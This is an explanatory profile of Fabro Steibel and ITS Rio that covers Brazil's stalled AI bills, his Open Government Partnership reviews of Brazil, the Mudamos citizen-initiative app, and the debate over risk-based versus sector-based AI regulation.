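# Fabro Steibel on AI governance, open government and Brazil's AI bills

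## Steibel, ITS Rio and Brazil's AI bills

Fabro Steibel is the executive director of the Institute for Technology and Society of Rio de Janeiro (ITS Rio), a non-profit that studies how digital technology affects law, politics and public life in Brazil. He trained as a communication researcher and worked for years on online public consultations and on open government, policies that let citizens see and influence what the state does. By 2022, when he testified in the Senate, he had also joined the debate over how Brazil should regulate artificial intelligence.

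Congress has been having that debate since 2019 and has not yet passed an AI law. The Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, passed an AI bill, PL 21/2020 (PL stands for *projeto de lei*, or bill). The Senate wrote its own bill instead, PL 2338/2023, and approved it in December 2024. The Chamber received the Senate's text in March 2025 and had not voted on it by the end of November 2026.

### Steibel's career

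Steibel took his doctorate at the University of Leeds in the United Kingdom. The field was media according to the Open Government Partnership's profile *Fabro Steibel*, and communications according to the World Economic Forum's profile of him. He then did postdoctoral research at the Universidade Federal Fluminense (UFF), a federal university in the state of Rio de Janeiro. His subject was online consultation, in which a government publishes a draft law or policy on a website and asks the public to comment. He teaches new technologies and innovation at the Rio campus of ESPM, a private school of business and communication.

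Much of Steibel's research has been project work for international bodies. The Open Government Partnership, for which he assessed Brazil's commitments as an outside researcher, lists the European Commission, the European Parliament, the South American trade bloc Mercosur and Canada's development research agency, IDRC, among the funders of his projects. He has also held an open government fellowship at the Organization of American States and been a visiting researcher at the University of California San Diego and the United Nations University in Macao.

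The World Economic Forum lists Steibel as an affiliate of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which researches the internet and society. His biography for the 2024 e-Governance Conference lists him as an alumnus of the center, so the affiliation seems to have ended by then.

Steibel's closest post to AI regulation is his seat on the National Data Protection Council, which advises Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, but cannot make or enforce rules. The ANPD is the likely lead regulator for AI because it would also coordinate AI supervision under the Senate's AI bill. The conference biography and his entry in BrCris, a Brazilian database of researchers, both list the seat but don't give the dates of his term.

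The conference biography describes Steibel as a "lawyer", but the other profiles do not use the word and give his training as media or communications. None of them lists a law degree, so it is safer to treat him as a communication scholar who works on legal questions.

It is also unclear when Steibel became executive director of ITS Rio. The Org, a website that compiles organisation charts, gives October 2013, but no page from the institute confirms this. The only other evidence is ambiguous. A biography on the website of CopyrightX, a Harvard Law School course on copyright, last updated in February 2018, has "Chief Project Officer" in the heading and "Executive Director" in the text. He may have held one post and then the other, with only half of the page corrected. He was certainly executive director by 2018. The 2024 conference biography is the latest dated one to list that title, and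 his undated profiles at the World Economic Forum and BrCris still do. ITS Rio's home page does not name a director.

### ITS Rio

The institute combines research with advocacy and teaching. Its stated mission is to help Brazil and the Global South respond "creatively and appropriately" to digital technology and to spread the benefits widely. ITS Rio says its staff analyse the legal, social, economic and cultural sides of technology and press for public policies and company practices that protect privacy, freedom of expression and access to knowledge. It therefore comments on bills as a participant in the debate with declared aims. Columbia Global Centers, Columbia University's network of overseas offices, describes ITS Rio as an independent think tank whose founders had already worked in the field for more than ten years.

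ITS Rio's research covers four areas: innovation, education, democracy and technology, and law and technology. It runs short courses, a postgraduate specialisation in digital law and an international fellowship programme. A good part of its recent output is about AI, including reports on AI in the labour market and on regulatory sandboxes, and the 2025 proposal for a Brazilian AI Safety and Opportunities Institute. Regulatory sandboxes are supervised settings where firms test a product under adapted rules for a limited time. Other reports cover competition policy and climate action.

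Steibel runs ITS Rio with others, including Carlos Affonso Souza, a law professor at Rio de Janeiro State University who also holds the title of director, according to Souza's World Economic Forum profile. Souza sits on the executive committee of a global network of more than 100 internet research centres, which has its own projects on AI and inclusion. Because several people run the institute and its staff publish under its name, an ITS Rio report is weak evidence of Steibel's own views unless he signed it or spoke for it.

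ITS Rio advises on rules for large technology companies, so it matters who funds it. According to a company database run by the software firm Koala, no single funder may supply more than 20% of the institute's support, and a growing share of its income comes from its courses. The wording suggests that the institute wrote this description itself. The Civic Tech Field Guide, a directory of civic technology projects, records two grants from Luminate, a philanthropic foundation, of $575,000 in 2017 and $900,000 in 2019.

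If the cap applies to each year's income and the 2019 grant all arrived in one year, ITS Rio would have needed an income of at least $4.5 million that year to stay within the cap. If the grant was spread evenly over three years, it would have needed at least $1.5 million a year. The directory does not give the period of the grant. Neither source lists all the funders, so it is unclear how much of the budget, if any, comes from technology companies.

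### From PL 21/2020 to the Senate's vote

When one of the two houses of Brazil's Congress passes a bill, it goes to the other for revision. If the second house changes the text, the bill returns to the first, which makes the final decision on whether to keep the changes. This rule has shaped the history of the AI bills.

The earliest of these bills was introduced in the Senate by Styvenson Valentim in 2019, and Senator Veneziano Vital do Rêgo added another in 2021. PL 21/2020, by the deputy Eduardo Bismarck, advanced furthest at first; the Chamber passed it and sent it to the Senate. In 2022 a commission of jurists worked on a new draft for the Senate, and in 2023 Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, introduced a bill based on the commission's work. At least four AI bills were then before the Senate, according to *Marco regulatório da inteligência artificial no Brasil*, an opinion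 article on the site RedeGN.

Pacheco's bill was PL 2338/2023. In August 2023 the Senate created a temporary committee to examine all the AI proposals, and they moved forward together. The switch from PL 21/2020 to PL 2338 also gave the Senate, rather than the Chamber, the final say.

Senator Eduardo Gomes was the committee's rapporteur, the member who writes the report and proposes the text for a vote. He presented one full rewrite, or substitute text, on 4 July 2024. The last dispute was over passages that would have required AI systems to respect the integrity of information and help combat disinformation. According to Brasil de Fato, Gomes removed some contested passages, government and opposition reached a deal, and the committee approved the bill on 5 December 2024 by a symbolic vote, a procedure for agreed texts in which members do not register individual votes. Senators proposed nearly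 200 amendments to the bill before the full Senate approved it on 10 December.

### What the bill requires

PL 2338 resembles the EU AI Act of 2024 in its basic design. The European law bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and imposes heavy duties on "high-risk" uses in areas such as hiring, credit and policing. For chatbots and synthetic media, it mainly requires disclosure. Most other uses face almost no new duties, although developers of general-purpose models must follow a separate set of rules.

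The Brazilian bill, too, bases duties on a system's level of risk, judged by its likely effect on human life and fundamental rights, as Brasil de Fato (2024) explained on the day of the vote. It bans uses of "excessive risk" and requires the organisations responsible for "high-risk" uses to assess their impact and keep them under human oversight. People have a right to know when they are dealing with an AI system and not to suffer unlawful discrimination by it. Those affected by a high-risk system can also ask for an explanation, contest the result and seek human review. AI developers would have to pay rights holders for using protected works, a duty that Caldero (2026), in *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright*, singles out because of what it could mean for news publishers. Supervision would fall to a National System for AI Regulation and Governance (SIA), in which the ANPD coordinates sector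 regulators.

The government has since sent Congress a companion bill to establish the SIA. It probably did so because Brazil's constitution lets only the president propose laws that create or reorganise executive bodies, which left the system of regulators designed by senators open to challenge. The two bills now depend on each other, since the duties in PL 2338 would have little force without an authority to apply them.

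Critics objected to the bill well before it left the Senate. The IAB, a national lawyers' institute, examined Gomes's text of July 2024 and found a model of "extreme complexity" with deep technical regulation. It advised regulating the uses of technology through general principles, because rules tied to a technical standard soon become obsolete. But a risk-based law also regulates uses, so the disagreement is over how much detail belongs in the statute and how much a regulator should settle later. An opinion article in Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2026) warned that a law meant to give firms predictability could create uncertainty instead if the Chamber kept the text unchanged.

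### In the Chamber since 2025

The Senate sent the bill to the Chamber on 17 March 2025, according to the Senado Federal's official record, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*. In April the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, created a special committee to report on it. His order, the Câmara dos Deputados' *Ato da Presidência* (2025), provided for 33 full members plus one rotating seat for the smaller parties, with a substitute for each. Luísa Canziani became chair and Aguinaldo Ribeiro rapporteur.

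Their programme, set out in the Câmara dos Deputados' *Plano de Trabalho* (2025), began with public hearings from June to September, followed by the drafting of a report, then debate and a vote in committee. The hearings opened with basic questions, such as how to define an AI system and which models of regulation were available. They ran on schedule. Data Privacy Brasil (2025), a research organisation that followed the sessions, counted 12 hearings between 20 May and 30 September.

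The bill stalled at the second stage. On 9 June 2026 Motta ruled out a vote that week, Lins (2026) reported in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*. Ribeiro had not finished his report, and other urgent bills were blocking the Chamber's agenda. Motta also wanted to talk to the Senate first because, as the house of origin, it could strike out the deputies' changes, so a Chamber text without prior agreement might achieve nothing. By mid-July the vote had slipped until after the October general election, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026) reported that on 1 October the bill was still under discussion, with 37 other proposals attached to it.

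The AI bill was still stalled after the election, the columnist Matheus Leitão wrote on 23 November 2026. In *Após agro, Bíblia e bala, Congresso ganha a bancada das big techs*, Leitão (2026) blames a group of deputies close to the large technology companies. He says the companies want to delay the vote as long as possible, then strip the bill of substance by leaving risk classification and copyright to later regulation. His hard evidence consists of letters and briefing material that trade associations distributed to deputies' offices, but it concerns a different bill, on competition in digital markets. He gives no comparable detail to support his claim about the AI bill.

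Ribeiro, the rapporteur, has argued for looser AI obligations and visited Google, Meta and Microsoft on a trip at public expense, according to Lourenço (2026), in *Deputado que relatou incentivos bilionários atua para enfraquecer PL das Big Techs*. He was also rapporteur for a programme of tax breaks for data centres, which the government first expected to cost R$7.2 billion between 2026 and 2028. The article is hostile to him and relies on his opponents for comment, and visiting the companies does not prove that he got his views from them. Still, the evidence suggests that he will ask less of developers in his forthcoming report than the Senate did.

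Any such change would send the bill back to the Senate for another vote. The deputies elected in October take their seats in February 2027, so unless the Chamber acts before then, its partly new membership will decide on the text the Senate approved in 2024.

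## Open government, the Mudamos app, and AI in government and elections

Before he testified on AI, Steibel spent several years checking for the Open Government Partnership (OGP) whether Brazil's government had kept its promises to become more open. The OGP is an international body whose member governments publish action plans on transparency and public participation. Brazil was one of its eight founders in 2011 and hosted its first global summit in Brasília in 2012.

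### How an OGP review works

An action plan is a list of commitments, such as releasing health data or letting the public comment on the budget. Plans used to run for about two years. Brazil's current plan, with eight commitments for 2023–2027, is its first to last four years, according to the Open Government Partnership's *Action Plan Review* (2025).

Governments assess their own progress, but the OGP also has an Independent Reporting Mechanism (IRM), which commissions a researcher based in the country. The researcher reads the government's self-assessment, interviews officials and civil society groups, and holds at least one public event to gather information. The IRM then rates each commitment on how specific it is, how relevant it is to open government, its potential impact, and how far the government has carried it out. OGP staff, a panel of international experts, the government and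 selected civil society groups comment on the draft report before the public does.

A government can complete a commitment that changes very little. The final review of a plan therefore separately rates whether government practice became more open, on a five-step scale from "worsened" to "outstanding".

Steibel reviewed Brazil's second and third plans. He wrote a progress report and a final report on each, starting with *Relatório do progresso 2013-2014* (2017). His final ratings were:

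| | Second plan, 2013–2016 | Third plan, 2016–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Commitments | 52 | 16 |
| Complete | 34 (65%) | 3 (19%) |
| Substantial progress | 10 (19%) | 7 (44%) |
| Limited progress | 7 (13%) | 6 (38%) |
| Not started | 1 (2%) | 0 |
| Major or outstanding gain in openness | 9 (17%) | 3 (19%) |

The second plan did far better on completed commitments, but the share that made government much more open was about the same. The government also lost the trust of its partners over the plan. In his *Brazil End-of-Term Report 2013–2016* (2017), Steibel traced this to the final list of commitments, which civil society groups thought the government had chosen unilaterally, by criteria that were never clear. The groups stopped following the plan, and none of them responded officially when the government later put its progress report online for comment. A new working group with elected civil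 society members first met in December 2015, six months before the plan ended.

### The third plan

Officials and civil society groups drafted the third plan together during the impeachment of President Dilma Rousseff. Steibel (2018), in *Brazil Progress Report 2016–17*, considered the process a drastic improvement on the previous one. The public helped choose the themes, and government and civil society took turns leading the work on priorities.

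He was less impressed by the commitments that came out of it. Only two of the 16 could transform government practice, and ten could make only a minor difference. None was complete after the first year, compared with an average of 18% across OGP countries.

In the *Brazil End-of-Term Report 2016–2018* (2020), Steibel still judged the plan "limited in ambition and in implementation", but he found outstanding changes in free digital resources for schools and in public participation in the federal government's budget planning. At the midterm, he had rated only two commitments potentially transformative, the school resources and a database of prison inspections intended to help prevent torture. The database met the design criteria for an OGP star but ended without one, so the government must have made only limited progress on it.

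Under the open data commitment, the government had promised two pilot projects to match the data it released to what people wanted. An online consultation drew 593 contributions, and a health data competition in Brasília attracted more than 500 participants. The winning team mapped vaccination against human papillomavirus. The second pilot, on monitoring the construction of public nurseries, was still unfinished. An official at the planning ministry thought the health pilot had opened up useful data, while Carmela Zigoni of the research group INESC thought it had not changed the status quo. Steibel rated the gain in openness as marginal.

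His evidence was thin in places. For the progress report he invited 193 people from 111 institutions to take part. He received 21 survey responses and held 11 interviews with only eight people, some of whom spoke about several commitments. Nobody answered the survey or gave an interview about the commitments on innovation in public services and on the courts, so for those two he had to rely on documents and the monitoring meetings he attended.

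Steibel's main criticism was that the plan did not deal with party finance or corruption scandals, even though Operation Car Wash, a huge corruption investigation, was then exposing illegal payments between companies and political parties. He recommended that the next plan address both. He also wanted a consultation method that encouraged more ambitious commitments, a larger role for private firms, and the involvement of more public bodies outside the federal executive. He asked for a transition plan to protect the OGP process after the 2018 general election.

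*The Open Government Partnership*, an article on Brazil, the United States and the United Kingdom, was much harsher about the partnership. It concluded that all three governments had used it as a "smoke screen" to distract from corruption and secrecy. The missing commitments on party finance fit that account. But Steibel found that civil society had not made party finance a priority in the consultation either, so the government was not solely responsible for the gap.

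The advice about the election proved sound. Jair Bolsonaro won, and the Open Government Partnership later wrote that his administration had severely limited the ways the public could participate. The Open Government Partnership (2024) found that participation had been deficient in Brazil's fourth and fifth plans, but that the country fully or substantially completed 72.3% of its commitments under the fourth and 66.7% under the fifth, compared with 62.5% under the third.

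### Research on online consultation

Steibel's academic work examines what people can do once a government has invited them to comment online. His main argument is that a website's design shapes the political discussion on it. A comment box lets people give reasons and answer one another, while a voting button can attract far more participants but doesn't let them explain their choice or question anyone else's.

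Two Brazilian consultations illustrate the difference. In 2009 and 2010 the Ministry of Justice consulted the public on the Marco Civil, a bill of internet rights that became law in 2014. It published the text on an adapted blog where registered users could comment on each part, and received just over 2,000 contributions. The state government of Rio Grande do Sul asked citizens for proposals on road traffic, and officials merged the 2,100 they received into 600. Visitors to the website were then shown random pairs of proposals and chose the better one in each. About 100,000 people cast more than 240,000 votes, and the government gave priority to the top ten proposals.

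The traffic site suited the early stage of policymaking, when a government wants to know which problems matter most to people. Steibel considered comment boxes essential for drafting a law. His study compared the two sites' features but did not analyse what people wrote on them, so it shows which kinds of discussion were possible, but not how good the discussion was or whether it changed the policy.

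### Mudamos and the signature threshold

ITS Rio then built Mudamos ("we change"), a phone app for signing citizen-initiative bills, which can enter Congress if enough voters support them. The institute's own accounts differ on whether the app came out in March or April 2017.

Brazil's constitution requires signatures for such a bill from at least 1% of the national electorate, spread across at least five states, with at least 0.3% of voters signing in each of those states. The electoral court's 2026 estimates imply an electorate of about 155 million, so a bill now needs about 1.55 million signatures. In *Ciberdemocracia e lei por iniciativa popular digital no Brasil*, Santos (2024) calculated that 1,473,063 were needed based on the 2018 electorate.

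The national total is much harder to reach than the state minimums. Even a campaign that obtained exactly 0.3% in every part of Brazil would have only about 465,000 signatures, less than a third of what it needed. A new political party needs about 500,000 signatures. Konopacki, Albu and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Citizens’ Draft Bills for the Strengthening of Open Government Principles*, which Steibel co-wrote, that this made it easier to found a party than to propose a law.

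Campaigns have collected enough names on paper, but Congress has no practical way to check more than a million of them. Sympathetic members have instead introduced the bills as their own. Four became law this way, including the Clean Slate Law of 2010, which bars politicians convicted of corruption from standing for election. When Steibel and his co-authors wrote in 2018, Congress had never formally accepted a bill as a citizens' initiative.

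### How the app works

The voter first has to register. GovInsider's *Brazil looks at Blockchain for citizen participation*, written while ITS Rio was still building the platform, described a system that would link each signature to the voter's unique electoral number. An authority could then check that the signatory was a registered voter and had signed only once.

The app then signs the bill with a pair of digital keys, according to ITS Rio's *Mudamos*. In such a system, the user's private key produces the signature, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If somebody changes the signed text, the check fails. ITS Rio has published the code, so outsiders can verify signatures without relying on the institute.

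Finally, the app records the lists of signatures in a blockchain each day. A blockchain is a record that many computers share, which makes it very hard to change an old entry unnoticed. The Brazilian company OriginalMy supplied this part of the system, according to the cryptocurrency news site CriptoFácil. ITS Rio says that nobody, including its own staff, can manipulate a list once it is in the blockchain. The institute should not be able to add or remove names, because it both runs the app and campaigns for electronic signatures.

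GovInsider called blockchain "foolproof to hacks", which is an overstatement. The blockchain protects a list only after the app has recorded it, so any false signatures on the list would be preserved along with the real ones. The keys do not prevent false signatures either, because they show only that a particular key signed the bill, and somebody who registered with another voter's details would also have a working key. The app's security therefore depends heavily on how well it checks identity at registration, and ITS Rio's description does not mention a biometric check. The institute itself wrote in *Blockchain para aplicações de interesse público* (2019) that there was still a long way to go before the technology's wider effects would be visible.

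Brazil's electoral court, the TSE, has a stricter system for people who want to support the creation of a new party. The voter must generate a code in the court's official app, and a party representative must enter it within 60 seconds (TSE, 2024). Only voters whose fingerprints or other biometric data the court has collected and checked can use the system. That makes impersonation harder, but it excludes the about 26 million people (17% of the electorate) who had not registered biometric data by 2026.

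The legal objection to Mudamos is that federal law does not say whether electronic signatures count for a citizens' bill. Konopacki and colleagues replied that Brazil had recognised digital signatures since 2001 and already used them in court proceedings. They also supported changing the rules, and said that Mudamos had become a reference for drafting PL 7574/2017, a bill to regulate electronic signatures that was then before the Chamber of Deputies. Santos later concluded that the app was compatible with Brazilian law and technically workable, although he recommended improvements. But his finding does not oblige Congress to accept the signatures, and without clear rules a campaign could collect 1.55 million of them and still need a member of Congress to adopt its bill.

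### What Mudamos has achieved

LATINNO's *Mudamos App*, an entry in a database of democratic innovations in Latin America, reports that the app has had more than 100,000 downloads. If 100,000 users all signed the same bill, they would supply about 6% of the signatures it needed. Downloads are a poor measure of use, and neither LATINNO nor ITS Rio gives a total for signatures or names a federal law that began in the app.

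Mudamos had better prospects in the cities. The constitution sets the municipal threshold at 5% of voters, and ITS Rio says 300 signatures are enough in most municipalities, which is 5% of a town with 6,000 voters. João Pessoa, the capital of Paraíba state, had allowed electronic signatures since 2015 but had no secure way to collect them until it adopted the app. Its law also cut the threshold to 0.5%, although Steibel and his co-authors do not explain how a city could go below the constitutional figure.

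In October 2017, with support from ITS Rio, João Pessoa held a *virada legislativa*, an event at which residents turned their ideas into draft bills and city councillors helped improve them. Allan Santos studied how residents used Mudamos to prepare bills on transport and movement around the city. CriptoFácil reported that the council took up every proposal that people voted for in the app, though this does not mean that it passed them.

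ITS Rio paid for the app with an award from the Google Impact Challenge, a grant competition, so at least one large technology company has funded the institute. The award was for a civic project and is not evidence that Google influenced ITS Rio's views on AI.

### More signatures, but not necessarily more laws

Steibel and his co-authors doubted that electronic signatures would be enough. They compared Brazil with Spain, which legalised them for citizens' bills in 2006. Spaniards started 49 signature campaigns before that reform, about two a year, and 93 after it, more than eight a year. But the average was only four a year between 2006 and 2011, and most of the increase came after 2011, during a severe economic and political crisis, so the new rules probably explain only part of it. Only two citizens' bills had ever become law in Spain.

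Brazil had done better with the bills that reached Congress, passing four out of five. The paper attributes this partly to heavy press coverage and partly to the bills' adoption by sponsors in Congress, which gave them an easier path. ITS Rio wanted Mudamos's verified signatures to free citizens from depending on a politician, but that dependence may have helped their bills pass.

The two anti-corruption bills they examined suggest why. The campaign for the Clean Slate Law, a network of more than 80 organisations, talked to legislators while still collecting signatures. Supporters of a later package, the "10 measures against corruption", failed to build similar cooperation, and deputies amended it so heavily that its authors no longer recognised it. The paper therefore recommends that citizens and legislators draft bills together, as they did in João Pessoa.

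The Senate has a simpler channel that lets people submit ideas without writing a bill. People have used it to influence 46 bills, according to The GovLab, a research centre on technology and governance. One came from an 82-year-old man who phoned to ask for larger print on medicine labels. But the channel had received more than 120,000 submissions, so very few influenced a bill, and each still needed a senator to take it up.

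### AI in government and elections

The GovLab article also discusses how AI could make this kind of participation more effective. As part of its work on automation in politics, ITS Rio helped create Pegabot, a tool that estimates how likely a Twitter account is to be automated. This estimate can help journalists decide which accounts to investigate, but it does not prove that an account is a bot or that its posts are false.

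Generative AI has since made it easier to fake a candidate's voice or image. In February 2024 the electoral court banned deepfakes in campaign material and required labels on other content made with AI. It is hard to find dated statements by Steibel on the court's AI rules for the 2024 and 2026 elections, on algorithmic transparency, or on the use of AI by Brazilian courts.

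## How Brazil should regulate AI: the 2022 testimony and the 2024 proposals

On 28 April 2022 Steibel testified at the first public hearing of the commission of jurists drafting a new AI text for the Senate. The commission's chair, judge Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, asked how the law should define AI, whether it should regulate the technology or its uses, and what legislators could do while the technology was still developing. According to the transcript, Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2022), Steibel answered with two "axioms", that the law should define AI by listing particular techniques and that its rules should follow a scale from prohibited uses to uses worth encouraging.

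He took both ideas from the EU AI Act, then still a proposal. He thought PL 21/2020, the bill the Chamber had passed, concentrated on risk and neglected innovation. He may have been right about innovation, but the criticism about risk was odd. Azevedo, Buarque and Pereira (2023), in a technical note for the digital rights coalition Coalizão Direitos na Rede, described the bill as mostly a set of principles and complained that it did not even provide for impact assessments.

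### A list of techniques

Steibel distrusted general definitions because experts had disagreed for at least 30 years about what AI was. He said Congress had not faced that problem with the Marco Civil because everyone agreed on what a computer network was. An early version of PL 21/2020 also misstated the OECD's description of an AI system, leaving out the data and the data model.

The EU's 2021 proposal combined a general definition of AI with a list of techniques in Annex I. Software counted as AI only if its developers had used at least one of those techniques. Steibel wanted Brazil to write its own list. Techniques not on the list would stay unregulated until someone added them, which he thought would protect low-risk and future technology.

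However, Annex I would not have protected much. It covered machine learning, systems built on logic or expert knowledge, and statistical and search methods, so it included nearly everything that people called AI. Brazil would have needed a much shorter list to get the effect Steibel wanted.

Virgílio Almeida, a computer scientist at the Federal University of Minas Gerais, warned at the same hearing that without a broad definition the law would leave "dangerous gaps" and miss some systems that threaten fundamental rights. He suggested starting from the effects of AI instead. Ig Bittencourt of the Federal University of Alagoas gave the example of an older medical system that had given a diabetic patient a fatal dose of insulin. It followed expert rules and used no machine learning. Annex I included expert systems, but a law limited to machine learning, an option one of the jurists had raised,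 would not have covered the insulin system.

The EU later dropped the list from Annex I, which now lists product laws. The final Act of 2024 defines AI by how it behaves, as a system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content or decisions.

A general definition has not settled the matter in Brazil either. In September 2025, Almeida told the Chamber's special committee that the bill's definition was imprecise, according to *Informação Técnica*, a summary by the Chamber's legislative consultants (Carneiro and Fernandes, 2025). He still wanted the law to focus on uses. He pointed out that facial recognition built for public services can also identify military targets, so the risk depends on the use.

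### A scale of rules

Steibel's idea of graded rules has lasted better. He divided the EU proposal into four categories: prohibited practices, high-risk systems that need safeguards such as certification, certain systems that use personal data, and small providers and users. He associated the last category with beneficial rather than risky AI, which he said the law would encourage through easier access and cheaper documentation. Brazil could use these categories to separate what it should prohibit from what it should promote.

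But the EU proposal supported small firms based on their size, whatever the risk of their products. It gave them priority access to regulatory sandboxes and required the bodies that certify products to consider their needs when setting fees. Even a startup selling a high-risk hiring tool would have qualified. For low-risk systems, the proposal mainly encouraged voluntary codes of conduct. Steibel was therefore recommending a level that the European scale lacked, for AI uses that the state would actively promote.

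He also said that Brazil would have to adapt the European lists completely, partly because open-source software was important in the Brazilian industry. This is a weak argument for a different list of techniques, because open source describes how developers share their code, and the same technique can appear in open and closed products.

His argument about facial recognition and structural racism was much stronger. Azevedo and colleagues cite research by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, who found that commercial face-analysis systems were most accurate for white men and less accurate for Black people and women. In 2021, 47% of Brazilians described themselves as brown and 9.1% as Black. A system with uneven error rates could therefore harm a larger share of people in Brazil than in most of Europe.

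Steibel also wanted the law to encourage AI in farming, which had money to invest and an urgent need to adapt to the climate. When the jurists asked questions, he gave the example of facial recognition that identifies sick cattle. If Brazil imposed heavy legal obligations on all facial recognition, he said, it would end up buying such technology from China instead of making it. He made the same point about driverless vehicles, since one that checks whether farm soil is wet enough for planting has little in common with a driverless car on a public road.

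These examples support rules based on how AI is used, but they undermine defining AI by technique. A cattle monitor and a police camera may use the same kind of machine learning, so a list of techniques would treat them alike.

He also cited a Chinese bus garage where a camera inspected tyres every week instead of every six months. He said this cut fuel use by 40%, but he gave no source, and the figure seems far too high for better tyre maintenance alone.

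### The "middle way"

Steibel returned to the Senate on 26 March 2024, when it was working on PL 2338/2023. His slides covered AI, innovation and work. In *O caminho do meio* ("the middle way"), Steibel (2024) argued for promoting protection and innovation together. He argued that combining AI regulation with the federal AI strategy (EBIA) and other laws would create more jobs.

He listed three risks:

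- **The definition of risk.** Legislators had to choose between an open and a closed definition. He set the EU AI Act beside PL 2338 but did not write down which approach he preferred.
- **Equal duties for unequal firms.** He linked this problem to European and Brazilian data protection law.
- **Forgetting the "European puzzle".** He presumably meant that the AI Act is only one of several EU laws on digital technology, and that Brazil could not copy it in isolation.

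In his slides, Steibel also argued more broadly that innovation in AI means wider access to rights and is not a synonym for large technology companies. His examples included a chatbot from researchers at the University of Campinas, a startup that fights the overuse of antibiotics, and a company that makes blood counts easier to get.

The health examples show why better access alone does not justify lighter rules. The 2023 version of PL 2338 classed health applications as high-risk, including those that help with diagnosis, so the blood test and the antibiotics tool would probably have faced heavy obligations. Easier access to a test helps people only if the result is reliable. At the 2022 hearing Estela Aranha, one of the jurists, described an American cancer system trained on hypothetical cases from a single leading hospital. She said she knew a woman who had her breasts removed on its recommendation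 and later learned that the operation had been unnecessary. Steibel's examples make a better case for helping small health companies meet the rules than for exempting them.

### ITS Rio's note of May 2024

Senator Eduardo Gomes, the rapporteur, released a draft substitute text on 24 April 2024. ITS Rio completed its unsigned response, *Nota Técnica substituto PL 2.338/2023* (2024), two weeks later.

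The institute first objected to the process. It said the hearings had lacked diversity and that senators, unlike Brazil's central bank after its consultations, had not told contributors which suggestions they had accepted or why. It asked for another round of public input using civic technology, in line with Steibel's earlier work on online consultation.

ITS Rio then proposed rebuilding the bill around competition, risk control and innovation. It said the draft did not address competition, although large companies were already buying or gaining control of new AI firms. It took its analysis from the UK's competition authority, which feared that companies would restrict access to the inputs needed to build AI models, use their existing market power to limit competition, and strengthen that power through partnerships. ITS Rio wanted faster antitrust procedures and AI tools to monitor AI markets.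 It also wanted the law to address jobs through school curricula and retraining.

ITS Rio complained that the draft put every use below high risk into one residual category and still imposed more than 20 duties on it, far more than the EU Act does. The institute did not list them, so it is hard to judge how heavy they were. Some may have added little to existing law. For example, the later text quoted in Data Privacy Brasil's *Contribuições à Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (2025) gives everyone affected by AI a right to data protection, but largely by referring to the existing data protection law.

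ITS Rio argued that compliance costs would push successful startups to sell themselves to larger companies, which can spread the cost more widely. It said the EU's impact assessment estimated that high-risk uses consume 4–5% of available investment. The European Commission actually estimated that compliance would cost up to 4–5% of investment in high-risk AI, which it expected to be 5–15% of all AI applications. The Commission also expected verification to cost another 2–5%, which ITS Rio left out although it would have helped its case. None of these averages shows how much more a small firm would pay relative to its size.

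### Sandboxes and research

The most detailed requests concerned regulatory sandboxes. Under Gomes's draft, authorities "may" authorise them. ITS Rio wanted authorities to have a duty to promote them, with enough staff and money for at least one, and to give small firms and startups priority. The EU Act has similar rules and also makes access free for small firms in most cases. ITS Rio acknowledged an OECD warning that sandboxes are inherently selective because authorities have limited time and money, so even a mandatory sandbox would help only some of the startups ITS Rio was worried about.

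The draft exempted testing, development and research only if developers did not put the system on the market. ITS Rio proposed to exempt marketed systems too, provided their purpose remained exclusively scientific, and claimed that Article 2(6) of the EU Act already did this.

That reading goes too far. Article 2(6) exempts systems developed and "put into service" solely for scientific research and development. It does not mention placing a system on the market, which the Act defines separately. Article 2(8) is closer to the Brazilian clause because it exempts research, testing and development before a system is placed on the market or put into service. The draft was therefore nearer to European law than ITS Rio suggested.

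### From a European scale to no fixed scale

ITS Rio's boldest request was that the Senate abandon "a priori" regulation by degrees of risk. Regulators would instead regularly review how each sector uses AI, and set risk levels and the matching duties according to the evidence. Two years earlier, Steibel had wanted a risk scale built into the structure of the law. He had said Brazil should decide for itself what belonged at each level, but had not suggested removing the levels.

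ITS Rio said this was because the risk scale had become more fragmented with every revision. Both the draft and the European law classified risk by the features of a use, its sector and a firm's place in the supply chain, and these criteria could give conflicting results. The institute also doubted that legislators could predict how people would understand AI in the near future. It cited a 2024 ruling by Brazil's federal audit court, the TCU, which favoured a more flexible approach, similar to the UK's, and warned that the main AI bills could endanger innovation.

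The spread of chatbots probably mattered too, although ITS Rio did not give it as a reason. ChatGPT came out seven months after Steibel's testimony. The same chatbot can suggest a recipe or help with a diagnosis, so its developer cannot assign it one level of risk in advance. A risk scale was also easier to support in 2022, before Brazilian legislators had attached duties to it. The note is unsigned, so some of the change may have come from Steibel's colleagues.

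The alternative had a serious gap because ITS Rio did not explain which duties would apply while regulators were still gathering evidence, or who would grade AI uses in sectors without a regulator. Dora Kaufman, a researcher who also favoured strong sector authorities, suggested at the September 2025 hearing that ministries could take on those sectors.

### The case for fixed levels

Azevedo and colleagues had argued the opposite nine months before ITS Rio's note. They supported PL 2338's combination of risk levels and individual rights, but wanted it to ban more uses, including predictive policing, emotion recognition and facial recognition for public security. The bill classed AI for criminal investigation as high-risk, which they thought would legitimise tools that no safeguard could make acceptable.

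The coalition cited wrongful arrests in Brazil and police trials of facial recognition in Wales. In one trial, more than nine in ten of almost 2,500 alerts pointed to an innocent person. The coalition considered this evidence enough to act on the precautionary principle.

The two sides disagree mainly about who should bear the harm while the evidence is uncertain. If the law sets risk levels in advance, some companies will pay for safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary. If regulators must first collect evidence, people may lose their freedom before a rule exists. Policing is especially hard for ITS Rio's approach because Brazil has no police regulator comparable to those for banks or medicines.

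The coalition also wanted to let the authority ban more uses later. This partly answers ITS Rio's complaint that fixed levels are too rigid. It would not help a company whose product the law had wrongly classed as high-risk, because the proposal provided for adding restrictions but not for removing them.

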